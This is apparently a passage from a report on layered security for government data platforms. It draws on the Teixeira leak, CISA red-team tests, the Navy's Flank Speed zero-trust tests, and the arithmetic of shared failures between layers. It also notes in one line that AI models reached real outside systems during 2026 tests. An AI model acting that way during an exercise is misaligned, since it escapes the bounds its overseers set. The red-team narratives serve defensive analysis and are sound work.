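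The need-to-know rule failed because he could read a wide range of intelligence that he didn't need for his job maintaining computers. Supervision failed too. The Air Force inspector general found that people on his night shift sometimes worked alone for hours and that nobody monitored what they printed. Colleagues had seen him taking notes from intelligence reports, and supervisors told him to stop. Three people in the unit deliberately withheld what they knew from security officials, and the inspector general concluded that a full report would have shortened the leak by several months.

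Clearance, isolation and encryption fail every time against someone like Teixeira, because the system is designed to give him access, so it would be wrong to assign them a one-in-ten failure rate. Against a cleared insider, an agency should count only the layers that can block or detect one, such as need-to-know filters, controls on printing and colleagues who report what they see.

An AI assistant would have made Teixeira's searches faster, but anyone who read its log could also have seen that a night-shift technician was repeatedly asking about Ukraine.

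### A red team inside a federal agency

Red teams, authorised testers who imitate attackers, can try one barrier after another and report how each performed, whereas breaches show only what attackers happened to do. In 2023, CISA tested a large civilian agency without warning its defenders. The team spent five months imitating a hostile state, then three months working with staff to improve the agency's defences. The team's first target was a group of servers running the Solaris operating system, followed by the agency's main Windows network.

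| Barrier | What happened |
|---|---|
| Updates to a public web server | Failed. The agency had left a known flaw unfixed for three months |
| Solaris passwords | Failed. One weak password opened many servers because they had nearly the same accounts |
| Separation of Solaris from Windows | Held until the team obtained Windows passwords by another route |
| Protection against phishing emails | Failed. One employee triggered the team's malicious software |
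| Identity management system | Held in part. It blocked common ways of reusing stolen credentials, but some accounts were outside it |
| Separation of administrators | Failed. Two kinds of administrator sometimes used the same login server |
| Extra protection for sensitive servers | The team noticed none |
| Monitoring | Failed. Defenders did not appear to be investigating the test when CISA told them about it |

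The decisive weakness on the Windows network was a file of passwords for several powerful accounts, which a former employee had left in an open folder. Two of those accounts had kept the same password for more than eight years, and neither was in the identity management system. The team used them to reach the login server that administrators shared, and waited there until a domain administrator, who controls the whole Windows network, logged in. The team then took over the administrator's session and copied the credentials for every account.

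The Solaris servers give a clearer example of a shared failure. A few had different passwords from the others, which kept the team out of them for a while. But the agency's security scanner regularly logged in to every server to look for weaknesses. A mistake in how the scanner ran commands let the team capture its password and use it to get into the remaining Solaris servers.

Monitoring failed for several reasons. The security software detected some of the team's tools, including the original phishing program, but staff didn't always read its alerts. Because of a fault, one of the tools sent out eight gigabytes of data in an afternoon, and no one treated it as unusual. System administrators spent weeks looking into suspicious activity, but the security team didn't know about their work.

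CISA concluded that the agency needed defence in depth, with more varied layers. The test supports this, since the barriers that worked best didn't accept the credentials the team already had. The test can't show how often real attackers would succeed, because it covered one agency and was carried out by a skilled team that had months to keep trying.

### Two tests with the same methods

CISA published a more recent comparison in August 2026. Its testers attacked a government services organisation and a water utility at the same time, using nearly identical methods, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026). They eventually gained full control of the main network at both. They also compromised both organisations' cloud systems, as Paganini (2026) reports in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*.

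IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes how the testers got into the government organisation. A web application still had its default passwords, which let them send convincing emails from an internal address. After reaching four workstations, they found that the organisation's certificate service let any user request a certificate in someone else's name. A certificate proves identity much as a smart card does, so the testers could log in as the most powerful administrators. The organisation had other defences, but many of them presumably accepted those certificates.

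The two organisations differed mainly in how they responded. The utility's staff disconnected infected machines in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. According to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), they stopped the first intrusion, and the testers continued from an assumed breach, in which testers start with access. At the government organisation, thousands of false alarms hid the real ones, and the testers read the security team's email to see whether anyone had noticed them.

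Starks (2026) reports the same contrast in *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated CISA attack*, but two organisations are too few to support the headline's claim about two sectors. The comparison is still useful because the attackers and methods were so similar, which makes it easier to attribute the difference to the defenders.

Earlier military tests also suggest that people matter as much as equipment. The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, wrote in its fiscal 2022 report that even partial use of zero trust could help commands keep working through a cyberattack if they had well-trained, experienced defenders.

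### What the Flank Speed tests measured

Flank Speed, the US Navy's unclassified cloud service, runs on Microsoft products and is approved for Level 5 data. PEO Digital, the Navy office responsible for it, reports that the service had more than 560,000 users. In the summer of 2023, the Pentagon's zero-trust office sponsored a test of Flank Speed against the office's target-level activities. A second test in the spring of 2024 also covered the advanced activities.

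Both were purple-team tests, in which attackers and defenders work together instead of surprising each other. The second took two months to prepare and one month to carry out, and combined simulated attacks with demonstrations of the service. Flank Speed met all 91 target activities and 60 of the 61 advanced ones, well before the department's 2027 deadline. GovCIO Media's *How the Navy Is Scaling Zero Trust With Flank Speed* gives the same total of 151 activities.

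This is better evidence than a self-assessment checklist, because testers from the Army and MITRE took part. But PEO Digital and Microsoft also took part, and both had an interest in a good result. Randy Resnick, then the Pentagon's chief zero-trust officer, said the result demonstrated that these defences work "very effectively" against the latest attacks. The published figures don't support so broad a claim, because they give the number of completed activities but not how many attacks the testers tried or how far each one got.

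The count also doesn't measure whether the activities would fail together. Flank Speed could pass separate tests of its login system, device checks and data protection, yet lose all three to someone who stole a key that all three rely on. Testing for that would mean giving the mock attackers such a key, or a top administrator's account, and seeing what still stopped them.

### Results that stay secret

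The most relevant military results are often classified. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) discusses the system that commanders use to run air operations, but leaves the system's cyber weaknesses to classified reports. Testers couldn't collect usable data on a newer version of the software, partly because of decisions by system administrators and poor support from the programme office, so even people with access to the classified reports lacked the answer for that version.

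Another entry covers Cloud-Based Command and Control, an air defence system that runs on Cloud One. The Air Force completed an operational assessment of the system in September 2025, but DOT&E was still waiting for the analysis when the annual report went to press. No public test result is therefore available to compare with what intruders later did to Cloud One.

Officials have a good reason to keep unfixed weaknesses secret, because a list of them would help attackers. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the layers are as independent as officials assume. The public learns about some failures but hardly any of the attacks that a layer stopped, so it can't calculate a success rate.

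The gap is widest for AI platforms. No published red-team result seems to exist for GenAI.mil or for an assistant on a classified network. The tests of Claude that the California court described compared the quality of its answers, not its resistance to attack. In its fiscal 2023 report, DOT&E said it was developing ways to test AI systems before military commands began using them, and that cross-domain solutions, one of the most independent layers, needed further evaluation.

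Agencies could learn a lot from running more tests, even if they didn't publish the results. Ruling out rare failures takes many tests, but a serious shared weakness would show up much sooner. If the true rate were one in 48, as in the example with the captured account, 150 attacks would have about a 96% chance of at least one success. Human red teams can't run 150 campaigns that each last five months, but AI agents could attempt many shorter ones. Models reached real outside systems during tests in 2026, which is a reason to isolate such exercises carefully.

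### Whether more layers can make a system less safe

Every new layer adds software that may have flaws, settings that may be wrong and accounts that attackers may steal. In the CISA test, the testers got into the last of the Solaris servers through the scanner, which was itself a security measure. They also found a likely route through the agency's identity management server into the separate network where the agency's defenders worked.

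A small change to the arithmetic shows when this matters. Let p be the chance that a layer fails, n the number of layers and s the chance that an attack finds a flaw in a particular layer that opens all the others. If s is small, the chance of success is roughly:

pⁿ + ns

If p is one in ten and s is one in 500, about 140 attacks in 10,000 would succeed against two layers, 70 against three and 81 against four. The fourth layer stops a few more attacks but lets in more new ones than it stops.

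The political scientist Scott Sagan made a related argument in 2004 about guards at nuclear sites. One of the extra guards may be a traitor, each guard may assume that somebody else is keeping watch, and having more guards may encourage managers to take more risks. The second problem appeared at the agency CISA tested, where defenders didn't monitor one type of internet traffic because they believed their parent organisation was doing it.

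These are strong reasons not to add products carelessly, but they apply much less to a layer that has no power over the others. An attacker who takes over a scanner that can log in to every server can do the same, while one who breaks a filter that can only remove passages from an answer gains only what that filter was blocking. The value of s depends mainly on how much authority a layer has, so agencies can lower s by designing layers that can refuse access but never grant it.

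Removing layers would not have protected the agency in the CISA test either. The separation between Solaris and Windows forced the testers to find a second way in, and the identity management system blocked several of the testers' techniques. Removing unnecessary accounts simplifies a system but keeps these barriers. After the test, the agency removed more than 30% of its Windows service accounts.

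### How to make the layers less alike

Separating the administrators is probably the best place to start. Suppose the key service has its own administrators, who use accounts that the rest of the platform doesn't recognise. The captured account from the first example now opens only two of the three layers, and the attacker must still defeat the third:

(1/50 × 1/10) + (49/50 × 1/1,000) ≈ 0.003

About one attack in 336 would succeed, compared with one in 48 before, a sevenfold reduction without any additional layer. The reduction holds only if the two groups don't share a login server or keep both sets of passwords in the same folder.

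An agency could also give the layers separate sources of information. KITE's security officer could keep a membership list inside the key service, apart from the main directory. Adding the analyst to KITE in the directory would then get past the label filter, but the key service would still not unwrap D3's key. Staff would have to update two lists, though, and a new KITE member may wait a day for access if someone forgets one.

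Labels are harder to duplicate because most layers have to read the same one. The platform can hold back any document that has no label, and a second program can search new documents for KITE's code names and subjects before they enter the store. This program should be able to add restrictions but not remove them. If D3 arrived marked Secret but without its group, the program might catch the mistake.

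Using different suppliers for the cloud, the identity provider and the key service reduces the damage one company's mistake can do, provided their products don't rely on the same code. It also costs more and gives staff more systems to learn, which can lead to mistakes. A small agency might reasonably use one supplier for most of its platform and keep only the master keys and the logs elsewhere.

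Logs should go to a system that the platform's administrators can't change, and the security team should be able to communicate without using the network it is investigating. In the CISA test, defenders discussed their investigation using accounts on the network that the attacking team already controlled. An agency also needs a second way to deliver urgent fixes, in case it has to shut down its control plane.

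An agency can check this work by assuming that it has lost one shared part and asking what would still protect D3. Testers might receive a cloud administrator's account in one test, a copy of the identity provider's signing key in another and a version of D3 without its KITE label in a third. If the same loss defeats the filter, the key service and the logs, the agency should count them as one layer until it has separated them.
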